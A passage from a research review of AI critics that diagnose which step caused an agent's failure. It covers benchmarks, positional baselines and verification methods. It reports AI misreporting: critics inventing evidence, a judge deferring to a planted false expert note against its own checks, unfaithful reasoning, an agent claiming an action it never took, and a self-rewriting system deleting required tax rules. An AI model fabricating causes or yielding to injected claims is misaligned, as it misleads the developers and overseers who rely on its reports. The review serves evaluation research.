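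The other 530 failures still have causes, because giving up can be the mistake that loses the run. The 11.1 percent is the share of failures in which the agent did irreversible damage that a program can confirm. That share was 87.4 percent in a benchmark of telephone support tasks and 7.6 percent in one of software repair. The software figure counts a run as lost only if the software still fails its tests after the reference repair. It rises to 52.4 percent if a run counts as lost once the reference repair no longer fits the changed files.

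The critics' low scores need a similar qualification. GPT-4o tended to name an early cause, which is what a developer usually wants. When Naagarajan and Streif told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, that the answer for an omission is the step where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 percent on one group and from 5 to 31 percent on another. Much of its error had come from answering a different question, although it still didn't beat the last-step rule. All of these critics are several model generations old, so the results are better evidence about the labels than about what a current critic can do.

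### Positional lift

Naagarajan and Streif propose to report how far a critic does better than the best positional rule, which they call positional lift:

*L* = Acc(*f*) − *A*ₚₒₛ

Acc(*f*) is the accuracy of method *f*, and *A*ₚₒₛ is the accuracy of the best positional rule on the same runs. The rule is chosen on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, so that it isn't picked for happening to suit the runs it is tested on. The score is averaged over many such divisions. An interval is also calculated for the lift, along with a test of whether chance could explain it.

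For the CaptainAgent teams in Who&When, the best of the three rules is to always name the first step, which is right in 15.9 percent of runs. Published accuracies range from 12.5 to 51.6 percent, so the lift over this rule ranges from 0.125 − 0.159 = −0.034 to 0.516 − 0.159 = +0.357. The lowest accuracy came from GPT-4o reading the whole record, and it would have done better by always blaming step 1.

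The result depends on which rules are allowed. Naagarajan and Streif also tested every rule that always names the same step number, and found that always naming the second step is right 26.0 percent of the time. The table's last column uses this stricter comparison.

| Method | Accuracy | Lift over first step | Lift over second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole record | 0.125 | −0.034 | −0.135 |
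| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 0.254 | +0.095 | −0.006 |
| AgenTracer, without the answer | 0.373 | +0.214 | +0.113 |
| AgenTracer, with the answer | 0.429 | +0.270 | +0.169 |
| RAFFLES | 0.516 | +0.357 | +0.256 |

GPT-4o's lift therefore disappears when the baseline is always guessing step 2, but the later systems still clearly beat that baseline. On Magentic-One, the last-step rule is right 12.1 percent of the time. With GPT-4o, all three basic procedures scored lower than that, and the combined procedure scored barely higher, at 12.3 percent. RAFFLES has a lift of 0.155 on Magentic-One, but AgenTracer's lift of 0.086 is too uncertain to count as an advantage because its interval runs from −0.05 to +0.21.

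Critics can also earn a high lift where position is a poor guide to the error. Two fairly small models that looked for the first wrong line in written solutions to mathematics problems beat the positional rules on all four sets, by up to 0.327. A positive lift is good evidence that a method used the text it was given, at least if the rules it beat were the best available. A negative lift is harder to interpret, because the critic may have learned nothing from the run or may have looked for an early cause where the label marks the end.

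### When the experts disagree

Positional rules show that a score can overstate a critic's ability. In and colleagues, whose example of two analysts blaming different steps appeared in the previous section, argue instead that critics' scores are too low because each failure has only one accepted answer.

The MP-Bench collection contains 289 failures. Of these, 169 come from Magentic-One and average 33 steps, and 120 come from CaptainAgent teams and average 8 steps. Three experts independently judged whether each step of every run had helped cause the failure and, if so, explained why and what the agent should have done. This took about 346 hours. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a cause, 56.1 percent were marked by only one expert and only 16.2 percent by all three. Disagreement between experts reached about 60 percent.

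MP-Bench therefore has no single right answer. It ranks the steps of each run by how many experts marked them and compares this ranking with the critic's. To get a ranking from a critic, In and colleagues ask it three times and count how often it names each step. The comparison uses a standard measure of ranked lists called nDCG, which divides the value of the critic's list by the value of the best possible one. The value of a list is

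DCG = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1)

where *g*ᵢ is larger the more experts marked the step that the critic put in place *i*. A step that all three experts marked is therefore worth most at the top of the list. A perfect ranking scores 1.

The score counts the first five places in a ranking and gives extra weight to steps on which the experts agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score of any single model on both sets of runs. It scored 0.79 on the CaptainAgent runs, where random ranking scored 0.31, and 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs, where random ranking scored 0.13. Groups of three different models did slightly better, scoring 0.82 and 0.50. In and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 compare the critics' reasons with the experts', and it gave most models between 7 and 8.3 points out of 10.

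They conclude that earlier low scores came from the design of the tests and not from any lack of ability in the models. They are right that a single label can be unfair, as it clearly is for the travel agent's steps 73 and 74. But their conclusion is too strong, for several reasons.

Experts in MP-Bench could mark as many steps as they saw fit, so a strict expert and a lenient one would disagree even if they had the same main cause in mind. The LongRCA annotators had to choose a single step, so their agreement, still only 40.3 percent, is a better measure of how often people differ about the cause itself.

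Having only one labelled answer per run also cannot explain most of the low scores. On Magentic-One, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 named the labelled step 13.8 percent of the time in 2025, going through each run one step at a time. A later method reached 34.5 percent with the same labels, so the early critics must have been missing correct answers. Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran a more direct check on 294 long runs. They scored critics against one annotator's answer, picked at random for each run, instead of the final label, and repeated this 10,000 times. If critics had been finding good answers that the final label left out, their scores should have risen considerably. The average score for reading the whole record rose only from 7.8 to 8.3 percent, and the best method's average rose from 21.8 to 23.5 percent.

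MP-Bench also compares its critics only with a random ranking. A ranking with five places covers most of an eight-step run, and if the experts tended to mark steps in certain positions, a fixed list such as "1, 2, 3, 4, 5" might score quite well. The models' scores on the longer runs are well above chance but far from perfect. The judge measures only whether a critic's reasons agree with the experts', and both could be wrong about what would have saved the run.

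Both complaints are about the labels. A critic can score well without understanding the runs if the labels cluster at one place in them, and a good critic loses points when several answers are reasonable but only one counts. The same benchmark can have both faults, so a critic's score can't be corrected just by adding or subtracting a few points.

### What an accuracy figure needs beside it

Suppose a critic names the right step 45 percent of the time. On the shop runs of Naagarajan and Streif, always naming the last step would be more than twice as accurate. On the CaptainAgent teams in Who&When, 45 percent would be a good result, though not the best. On LongRCA Bench, it would be the highest score so far and slightly above the rate at which two annotators agree.

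Anyone reporting this figure should therefore state which step counts as the cause and whether the label comes from a person's reading, a planted fault or a rerun. They should also give the best positional rule's accuracy on the same runs, the number of runs, and an interval for the difference between the two accuracies. If people made the labels, the report should include how often they agreed before discussing their answers. It should also include the length of the runs, because coming within five steps of the label by chance is much easier in a run of eight steps than in one of 150.

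A critic's score depends on the underlying model and on whether it was given the task's correct answer, which a developer may not have when a real customer's request fails. A critic may also give different answers when run again on the same failure, so a developer who runs it once sees only one of the possible answers. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran their method three times on the same 30 failures, any two runs agreed on the step only 50 to 57 percent of the time.

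Step accuracy doesn't measure whether the critic's reasons are correct. In Who&When and LongRCA Bench, annotators wrote down why each run failed, but the scores count only whether the critic named the right agent and step, so a critic that named the right step for an invented reason would get full marks.

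## Recognising an invented cause

A developer who repairs an agent relies on both the step the critic names and the reason it gives. Some false reasons can be exposed by checking the record alone. Others are consistent with everything in the record but describe something that had no effect on the outcome.

### How explanations go wrong

Some explanations cite evidence that does not exist. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, studied language models that diagnose failures in cloud services, where the record consists of alerts about errors and unusual measurements. In one of their examples, a model reports that disk activity rose on a database service at 12:05, but no such alert exists. In another, a model writes that it cannot use its tools, assumes that a log shows a refused connection, and then treats the refused connection as observed. The critic that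 reported an arithmetic mistake in the refund run made the same kind of error, since the agent's sum was correct.

A critic can also find the right step and misdescribe what happened there. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in the runs of a simulated support desk that handles refunds. In 50 runs, the agent used the right tool to look up a policy but gave it a made-up product code. A critic that checked every step found the faulty one in all 50 runs, but in 35 it reported that the agent had used the wrong tool. Mohammadi points out that some of these 35 answers are defensible, because a request for a non-existent product is also a call that doesn't help with the task. But a developer who took the answer literally would change how the agent chooses tools without fixing the made-up codes.

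Other explanations restate a symptom as if it were the cause. For five and a half hours on 18 July 2022, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace could not attach files to their support cases. Engineers traced the problem to a changed setting in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. In *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a language model given a summary of the incident said that file upload had failed, probably because of a "backend service, API, or database". This diagnosis repeats the complaint and then lists most of the places where such a problem could start. Riddell and colleagues describe a variant in which a web service logs an error "in a downstream service" and the model blames the web service, which only reported the error.

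An explanation may name a cause that began after the problem it is supposed to explain. In another example from Riddell and colleagues, a model attributes memory and disk problems that began at 12:15 to a background save that began at 12:20.

The hardest invented cause to recognise is a real error that did not affect the outcome. In some of Mohammadi's runs, the agent refunds an order without first checking that the customer is eligible. The customer is eligible, so the refund is correct and the outcome is the same as if the agent had checked. Of the 300 planted faults, 175 left the outcome intact in this way. A critic that reports the missing check is right, and the shop may well want to know about it. The missing check becomes an invented cause only if the run fails for some other reason and the critic blames the missing check. Such misplaced blame may be common, since most of the marked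 mistakes that Shen and colleagues tested had not lowered the agent's chance of success.

### Scoring the reason as well as the step

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 693 runs in which an agent gave a plausible final answer. For the 443 runs where the answer was wrong, annotators recorded the responsible step and the cause. Thirteen models judged every run and explained any error they found. GPT-5 compared their explanations with the annotators' and scored them on a five-point scale. The right-hand column applies the scale to the refund run.

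| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fabricated: misses the true cause and makes up evidence | "The agent miscalculated 15 percent of 200 euros." |
| 2 | Mislocated: a real error, but later than the decisive one | "The agent paid 30 euros when it should have paid 20." |
| 3 | Right step, wrong cause | "The agent misread the percentage in the policy." |
| 4 | Mostly correct but incomplete | "The agent opened the wrong document." |
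| 5 | Exact and supported by the record | "The agent opened last year's policy, which gives 15 percent." |

The scale does not cover a harmless error that came before the decisive one, such as opening another customer's ticket and then switching to the right one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, naming the annotated step in 41.1 percent of the wrong runs, with an average explanation score of 2.4. GPT-5 reached 32.7 percent and 2.0. The eight open-weight models averaged 10.9 percent and 0.8. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current critics probably do better.

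An average of 0.8 is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. Presumably a wrong run that the critic passed as sound counts as zero, so the averages mix missed errors with bad explanations. Two other results for Gemini help to separate them. Let *p* be the share of the 443 wrong runs that it flagged and *q* the share of the 250 sound runs that it passed. The average of the two shares was 64.2 percent, and Gemini judged 68.8 percent of all runs correctly:

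(*p* + *q*) / 2 = 0.642

(443*p* + 250*q*) / 693 = 0.688

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.81 and *q* ≈ 0.48. If missed runs count as zero, Gemini's explanations of the wrong runs it flagged scored an average of about 2.4 / 0.81, or 3.0.

Gemini named the annotated step in about half of those flagged runs. An explanation that names the wrong step should score no more than 2, so the explanations that named the right step must have averaged about 4 for the overall average to reach 3. This suggests that when a strong critic found the right step on these runs, it usually gave roughly the right reason too. Liu and colleagues report only averages, so we cannot tell how many of the remaining explanations were fabricated and how many only named a later step.

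Their worked cases suggest that a common mistake is to attribute the failure to a step after the original error. In one, an agent had to find out who published a paper. At step 1, while planning, it guessed Elsevier, and its searches never confirmed the guess. Qwen3-32B attributed the failure to step 4, where the agent stated its conclusion without evidence. Step 4 did lack evidence, but the guess had already shaped the search. In another case, a user wrongly told the agent at step 8 that a bird was a king penguin. DeepSeek-V3.1 attributed the failure to step 10, where the agent repeated the claim in its answer.

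How well a model diagnoses a failure also depends on the kind of error. Gemini found 64.4 percent of reasoning errors, with an average explanation score of 3.2, but only 14.6 percent of tool-use errors, with an average score of 1.3. A reasoning error may be plain from the text. For instance, GPT-5 detected that an agent had correctly calculated 0.3888 and then converted it to the wrong fraction. To judge a tool call, a critic has to track what earlier calls have changed, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this is difficult for models.

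These results come from hard cases, because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same judgement. The scoring seems sound, because GPT-5's scores on 100 explanations closely followed those of three human raters (rank correlation 0.86).

### Invented causes of computer outages

Engineers have used language models to diagnose computer outages for several years. Here too, researchers can plant the fault themselves.

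Riddell and colleagues gave six models the alerts from planted faults in two systems, along with a map of how each system's parts were connected. Each model had to list three possible causes, most likely first. The models had between 3 billion and 104 billion parameters, and a company could run any of them on its own computers. At best, a model's first answer named both the right place and the right type of fault 31 percent of the time on the easier system and 3.5 percent on the harder one.

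The researchers listed 16 reasoning failures and used GPT-5 to look for them in 3,073 of the models' records. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 30 records by hand and found them reliable. Records contained an average of 4.6 failures when the model answered in one pass and 5.1 when it alternated between reasoning and using tools. The most common group of failures included fabricated evidence, weak evidence, unsupported causal claims and causes placed after their effects.

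Four other failures were the clearest signs of a wrong answer: settling early on one explanation, repeating the same reasoning without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after the evidence had contradicted it. When one of these was present, the share of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower. These are associations, so harder cases may have caused both the bad reasoning and the wrong answers.

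Tran and colleagues took 950 public incident reports from five cloud services, removed any sentence that revealed the cause, and asked models to infer it from a summary of the incident. People read 375 of the answers, which came from three models, and judged 99 correct. Only seven of the 99 matched the engineers' account precisely.

Among the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained made-up facts and 73 contained faulty reasoning. Another 103 fitted no category. In the remaining 16, the model declined to name a cause because it had too little evidence. A short summary of an outage often leaves several causes open, so a careful engineer would probably have declined far more often than 16 times in 375.

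Common automatic scores do not reveal this problem. BERTScore, for example, compares the words of two texts by meaning and scores their similarity out of 100. GPT-4.1 averaged between 79.8 and 82.0 on the five services, although readers found only 34 of its 125 sampled answers correct. All eight models averaged between about 77 and 82, so the scores offer little help in distinguishing a good diagnosis from a bad one.

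The wrong diagnosis of the file-upload failure also scored well. Tran and colleagues explain that engineers often write a cause as "A happened because of B". The summary usually mentions A already, so a model can repeat A, get B wrong and still give a diagnosis that shares many words with the correct answer.

### What critics find in sound runs

A critic that finds a fault in every run looks excellent when tested only on failed runs. Mohammadi therefore mixed 100 runs without faults with the 300 that contained a planted fault, and let the critics answer that nothing was wrong. One critic saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The other two saw the whole run and had instructions to check each step.

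| Critic | Faulty runs flagged, of 300 | Sound runs flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, request and reply only | 184 | 33 |
| Same model, checking every step | 257 | 0 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, checking every step | 297 | 100 |

The smallest model reported a fault in every sound run. It also named the planted step in 222 of the 300 faulty runs, so it would have scored 74 percent on a benchmark of only faulty runs, with no sign of the false alarms. It gave only 15 different explanations across its 400 verdicts.

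The critic that saw only the reply was nearly as unhelpful on some kinds of case, flagging 13 of 17 correctly handled full-price refunds. When Mohammadi ran the same prompt two months later on a newer version of the software that serves the model, false alarms on the 100 sound runs fell from 33 to 23.

The step-checking critic raised no false alarms in 100 simulated runs, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, if one run in twenty contained a fault, only 55 percent of the critic's warnings would be correct. The simulated runs were also tidier than real ones. When a real agent worked at the same desk, the critic flagged 4 of the 47 runs that a program had passed. Each of the four contained a repeated call, which may or may not count as a fault.

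The same critic sometimes gave undeserved credit. One reply ended by claiming that the agent had also cancelled the customer's subscription, though nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. The critic went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and stated its confidence as 0.92.

Large models also raise false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 13 models at naming the responsible step, but the equations above put its *q* at 0.48, so it flagged about 131 of the 250 runs that had ended in a correct answer, or 52 percent. The same calculation gives about 17 percent for GPT-5. The rates on ordinary runs are probably lower, because some of these runs may contain real but harmless mistakes and Liu and colleagues selected them for being hard to judge.

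### Why critics invent causes

The best-tested explanation is that something in the prompt suggests the answer. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and open files to check an agent's work. Each judge assessed a run without any hint, then assessed it again with one added sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Judges gave three verdicts each time, and the majority counted. The false note overturned up to 40 percent of the initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the kind of task.

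In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still failed the run because the expert's note said it had failed. This was typical of the two stronger judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. In 67 percent of Sonnet's overturned verdicts and 75 percent of Opus's, the judge had reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In the rest, it made up support for the note or stopped investigating as soon as something seemed to confirm it. Two smaller judges made these last two mistakes more often.

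Brown and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which kinds of error a failed run contained, a task much closer to diagnosis. A note asserting that a certain kind of error was present led the judge to mark many more kinds of error. A note asking the judge to check for that error had much less effect. The effect was larger with "definitely" than with "might", and with an expert's opinion than with another model's. This part had no answer key, so it shows that the note changed the diagnosis but can't show how many of the added errors were false.

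A warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced the harmful changes from 18 to 5 percent of correct verdicts. It also reduced the useful changes, in which the note led the judge to correct a mistaken verdict, from 30 to 12 percent. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each task requirement reduced the harmful changes only to 16 percent.

Missing information is another well-supported cause. Four of Mohammadi's six fault types left the agent's reply unchanged, so a critic that read only the request and reply received the same text for the faulty run as for the sound one. It still flagged 34 to 76 percent of these faults, depending on the type. In all 151 pairs that could be compared, its verdict and reasons were identical for the faulty and the sound run. Its reasons for flagging those runs therefore could not have come from the fault.

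Riddell and colleagues removed one type of alert at a time from their outage data. Without alerts about measurements such as memory use, the models usually did 7 to 15 percentage points worse at locating the fault. Without alerts about calls between services, they often did better, apparently because these alerts were numerous and drew attention away from other connections. A critic can therefore go wrong because the deciding fact is missing or because there is too much other information around it. The experiment measured only how often the models were wrong, not how often they made up evidence to fill the gap.

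It is less certain that knowing the outcome misleads critics. A direct test would show a critic the same run twice and change only whether the critic is told that the run failed. Brown and colleagues ran a test close to this one, and on four of their five collections a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success. But they also presented the report as having an expert's authority, which a plain test result lacks.

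Liu and colleagues had three models read runs one step at a time, so that each model judged a step before seeing how the run ended. Average step accuracy rose from 24.3 to 36.6 percent. Hiding the ending may have helped, but so may the extra attention to each step. Reading this way nearly tripled the text the models had to read. Knowing the outcome can also be useful, as in the refund run, where a critic that knows the correct amount can see that 30 euros is wrong.

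Asking "What went wrong?" may also lead a model to name a cause because the question implies there is one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an incident in a system that diagnoses an agent's failures and rewrites its instructions. The agent had correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, but a data error marked the contract as compliant, so the system counted the report as a failure. It then diagnosed the report as the mistake and deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

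Riddell and colleagues saw something similar in their outage study, where every answer had to contain three causes. Models often padded the list with weakly supported causes when they seemed confident in only one or two. Neither observation compares two wordings of the same question, so the idea remains a conjecture. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the critics in Mohammadi's study raised false alarms even though they could answer that a run was sound.

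The last possible source of an invented cause is the order of the answer. A language model writes from beginning to end, so if it has to give its verdict first, the reasons that follow may only justify that verdict. Wahi tested this with a judge that rated the quality of 54 collections of computer code. Asking for the reasons before the score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6 to 51.9 percent.

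That is a gain of five collections out of 54, or three compared with the first version of the prompt. People scored only 15 of the 54, and a model supplied the other reference scores. The result is reason enough to change the order, which takes almost no effort, but it does not show that the earlier reasons were invented. All of Mohammadi's model critics wrote their reasoning first, and the smallest still marked every run as faulty.

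A critic's internal activity might also indicate a faulty step while its answer names a different one. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method makes this conceivable because it locates mistakes from the numbers a model computes while reading a run. Showing that it happens would require comparing a model's internal activity with its own answer about the same run.

### Hindsight and made-up reasons in people

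People make similar mistakes. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had participants read about little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and told some of them how the event had supposedly ended. Those participants rated that ending as more likely than the others did, and the details that pointed to it as more relevant, even when the ending was false. They were largely unaware that it had influenced them. Someone who knows the correct amount when reading the refund run may likewise overestimate the importance of the step with the wrong amount.

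Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence about invented reasons in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose what they thought was the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

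The comparison has limits, because people and language models can make similar mistakes for different reasons. The shoppers were also explaining their own choices, while a critic usually explains what another agent did. One can check that explanation against the run, but checking the critic's account of how it reached its verdict requires changing what the critic sees and watching whether the verdict changes.

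Language models also fail the second kind of check. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. A critic with this weakness can still be right about why an agent failed. An agent that explains its own failure can be wrong in both ways, and if it keeps the explanation as a reflection, the error may mislead it on later attempts.

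### Signs to look for in one explanation

The quickest check is to look up whatever the explanation cites. The step should exist, the quoted words should be there, and the agent should have done what the critic describes. This check also applies when a critic excuses the agent by blaming the task. In the refund run, calculating 15 percent of 200 is enough to rule out the supposed arithmetic mistake.

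If the evidence is real, the next thing to check is what the agent knew just before the blamed step. If the wrong value was already present, it came from an earlier step, and the explanation has probably named a symptom. The 30 euros at step 4, for example, come from the 15 percent in the document at step 2. The blamed step must also come before the damage it is supposed to have caused.

It also helps to cross out everything in the diagnosis that the failure report already contained. For the file-upload outage, this leaves only a list of places to look. A good explanation accounts for the particular result as well as the failure. Applying last year's policy would produce a payment of exactly 30 euros, whereas "an arithmetic mistake" could produce almost any wrong amount.

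A reader can also check whether the critic's prompt mentioned a suspected cause or an earlier reviewer's opinion. If it did, the critic's agreement is weak support for either. Comparing several explanations from the same critic, including some for runs that passed, can show whether it uses nearly identical wording for unrelated runs. That is a bad sign, as it was for the small model that gave only 15 different explanations for 400 runs.

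A confident tone is little evidence that a diagnosis is right, as the 0.92 for the imaginary subscription shows. It is more reassuring when the critic acknowledges that the record doesn't establish the cause, at least if it identifies the missing fact. None of these checks will catch a real error that didn't affect the outcome, because everything the critic reports about it is correct.

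## Tying the explanation to evidence in the record

A developer can look up the evidence for one explanation by hand, but with thousands of failed runs, the critic has to supply its evidence in a form that a program or another model can check. Researchers have tried several methods that don't rerun the agent: written rules, maps of which steps depend on which, repeated questioning, searches of long records, and access to the environment the agent worked in.

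### Rules that a run must obey

AgentRx, the diagnostic system built by Barke and colleagues, checks a run against a set of rules before a critic assigns blame. A language model writes the rules from the descriptions of the agent's tools, any written policy the organisation has, and the run itself. Some rules apply throughout the run, while others depend on what has happened so far. In one retail run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a rule that counted the options in the tool's reply, and the total did not match the agent's claim.

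Each rule *C* has a guard *G*, which decides whether the rule applies at step *k*, and an assertion Φ, which decides whether the step obeys it:

- if *G*(*k*) = 0, skip the step;
- if *G*(*k*) = 1, return Φ(*k*), which is "obeyed" or "violated", together with the evidence.

For the refund agent, one rule might be that the policy used must be current. Its guard equals 1 whenever a step opens a refund policy, and its assertion compares the dates on the document with today's date. Of the six steps, only step 2 opens a policy, so the rule applies only there. That policy expired last year, so the log records a violation at step 2, with the expiry date as evidence. A second rule might require every refund to equal the stated rate times the price. It applies at step 4, where the refund of 30 equals 0.15 × 200, so the log records no violation for the arithmetic.

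A program can check both of these rules. AgentRx uses a language model to check vaguer ones, such as "the agent must answer the customer's question". A critic then reads the run and the log, which it may overrule, and picks the first violation that is enough to explain the failure.

Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs, using GPT-5 as the critic with and without the log. The table gives the percentage of runs in which GPT-5 named the right step and the right failure type, out of nine types, averaged over three trials.

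| Runs | Step, plain critic | Step, with log | Type, plain critic | Type, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (39) | 29.9 | 42.7 | 30.8 | 43.6 |
| Faults in cloud services (42) | 80.2 | 81.7 | 58.7 | 59.5 |
| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6 | 34.1 | 35.6 | 41.7 |
| Nine other kinds of task (45) | 51.9 | 61.5 | 46.7 | 55.6 |

The log helped a good deal on two of the four groups. On the other two, the cloud and Magentic-One runs, the gain in finding the step was less than one run. Neither of these groups had a written policy to take rules from, which may be part of the reason. Even a cheaper version of the method, which writes all the rules at once, costs about 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the plain critic. On the nine other kinds of task, this version found the step in 47.4 percent of runs, less often than the plain critic did.

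A log of violations can also mislead a critic. In one cloud run, a database query failed because the service was unreachable, but most of the rules checked whether the agent had chosen the right query, which biased the diagnosis towards blaming the agent. In a Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. The critic instead attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51, which was a real violation but a consequence of the earlier error.

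Rules are also little help in detecting what is missing. The critic never gave the right type to the retail failures caused by missing information, with or without the log. A rule can also be wrong. If the customer bought the goods last year and the old policy still covers them, the agent breaks the rule about current policies by opening the right document.

### Following an error back to its source

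A dependency graph can separate a cause from its consequences. It has a point for each step and an arrow from each step to any later one that used its result. In the refund run, the check catches the wrong payment at step 5, so the search starts there:

- Step 5 paid 30 euros, a figure it took from step 4.
- Step 4 multiplied 15 percent, from step 2, by 200 euros, from step 3. The multiplication is correct.
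- Step 3 reports the right price for the order.
- Step 2 opened last year's policy. No earlier step told the agent to use that document.

The wrong value passed from step 2 to step 4, and then to step 5. Steps 4 and 5 correctly processed the input they received, so the failure is attributed to step 2.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label these arrows according to whether the later step builds on the earlier one, introduces a new error or corrects an old one. The model also marks results that no later step used. In the refund run, both arrows on the path would be labeled "builds on". If the agent had first opened another customer's ticket and then switched to the right one, the "correction" label would have removed that mistake from the list of possible causes.

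Before any of this, the model writes down how the task should go, seeing only the task, the tools and the wrong final answer, not the steps in between. An agent's reasoning can be consistent but start from a mistake, and a critic that reads the reasoning first may accept that mistake. After following the arrows, the model takes the three steps most likely to be at fault and checks whether correcting each would have produced the right result. It then compares its choice with the two steps on either side.

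With GPT-5.4 Mini, FALAT found the labelled step in 42.0 percent of the CaptainAgent runs in Who&When and 22.2 percent of the Magentic-One runs. When Rafi and colleagues removed the labels on the arrows, the scores fell to 37.3 and 18.8 percent. When they kept those labels but removed the summaries that let the model move from an overview of the run to its details, the scores fell to 31.7 and 17.2 percent. The plain critics they compared FALAT with used other language models, so we don't know how much it improves on a plain critic.

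*DeFA* describes a system that first draws arrows based on how agents communicate, such as from a request to its result. A model then adds arrows where one step uses information from another, such as a calculation that takes a number from an earlier search. Next, the system lists suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and chooses among those steps.

In one example, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, and another compared the lists at step 16. The answer at step 19 was five, but the correct answer was six. The table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the agent at step 16 left it out and used the film in eleventh place instead. The information was correct when it reached step 16, so the error began there.

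The table below gives results for each method using the same three recent models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Each cell gives the lowest and highest of the three scores in percent. Who&When Pro is the collection with planted faults.

| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain critic, whole record | 14.7–17.9 | 60.9–72.8 | 68.3–71.7 |
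| Halving the record | 31.5–37.5 | 60.9–64.7 | 64.3–70.3 |
| AgentRx | 35.9–39.7 | 64.7–67.9 | 63.7–69.0 |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7 | 69.0–71.7 | 76.3–80.3 |

DeFA finds the exact step about three times as often as a plain critic on Who&When. But the plain critic comes within three steps almost as often, so the graph mainly helps to choose the right step within a short stretch of the run. That precision matters most to a program that corrects one step automatically. (Most of these runs are short, which makes it easy to come within three steps.)

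DeFA's gain is smaller on the planted faults, which may stand out anyway, and AgentRx has no clear gain on them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a simple program that reads one turn at a time and beats GPT-4.1 on planted errors in another benchmark, but loses to it on natural ones. The paper also raises wider doubts about the labels in such collections.

With GLM-5.2, accuracy fell from 52.7 to 40.2 percent when the final judge saw the same suspicious steps without the arrows between them, so the arrows themselves help. With neither graph, the system still scored 36.4 percent, twice the plain critic's score, so a large part of the gain comes from dividing the run into segments and listing suspicious steps. In about 17 percent of the runs, the list did not include the labelled step, so the judge could not choose it. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the labelled step only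 17.2 percent of the time.

A language model draws most of the arrows, so it can miss one or invent one. An arrow is safest when the same value, such as the 30 euros, appears in both steps. A different problem arises when the agent gives up without issuing the refund, because there is no later step to trace back from.

Published scores for these systems also need careful reading. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* reports that its graph method, CHIEF, found the step in 52.0 percent of the CaptainAgent runs and 29.3 percent of the Magentic-One runs. When Rafi and colleagues reran CHIEF with three models, it scored 27.0 to 37.3 percent and 10.3 to 17.0 percent, respectively. CHIEF also retrieves worked solutions written by people for GAIA and AssistantBench, the collections from which Who&When takes its tasks, and a developer whose agent has failed at a new task will not have such solutions.

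### Questioning the critic's answer

A critic may choose a wrong step and then defend it. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses other model calls to check each proposal. The critic names a step and gives separate reasons to think that it contains an error, that no earlier error was decisive, and that correcting it would have saved the run. Three evaluators each check one of these reasons against the record and give a confidence score from 0 to 100. A simple program also checks that the proposed step matches the log. If the combined score from all four checks exceeds 350, RAFFLES accepts the proposal. Otherwise, the critic tries again using the evaluators' objections.

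Suppose the critic blames the payment at step 5 of the refund run. The first evaluator agrees that 30 euros is wrong. The second objects that the amount came from step 4 and the rate from step 2, which gives the critic a specific reason to check those earlier steps.

With Claude Sonnet 4 and up to two rounds of revision, RAFFLES raised accuracy from a plain critic's 29.4 percent to 51.6 percent on the CaptainAgent runs, and from 3.5 to 22.4 percent on the Magentic-One runs. But on Magentic-One, simply halving the record with the same model did almost as well, at 20.7 percent, a difference of one run out of 58. With a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, going through the record step by step did exactly as well as RAFFLES on these runs.

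It is also unclear how much the repeated questioning contributes. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 found the first mistake in a set of written math solutions 73.6 percent of the time. When asked for structured reasons, it did so 82.4 percent of the time with no revision, 79.9 percent with one revision, and 84.9 percent with two.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the critic kept the same wrong answer through every round in 20.6 percent of the CaptainAgent runs and 17.2 percent of the Magentic-One runs. They attribute this to evaluators that were consistently overconfident. An evaluator reads the same record as the critic, so it can easily misinterpret the same passage.

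### Reading a long record in pieces

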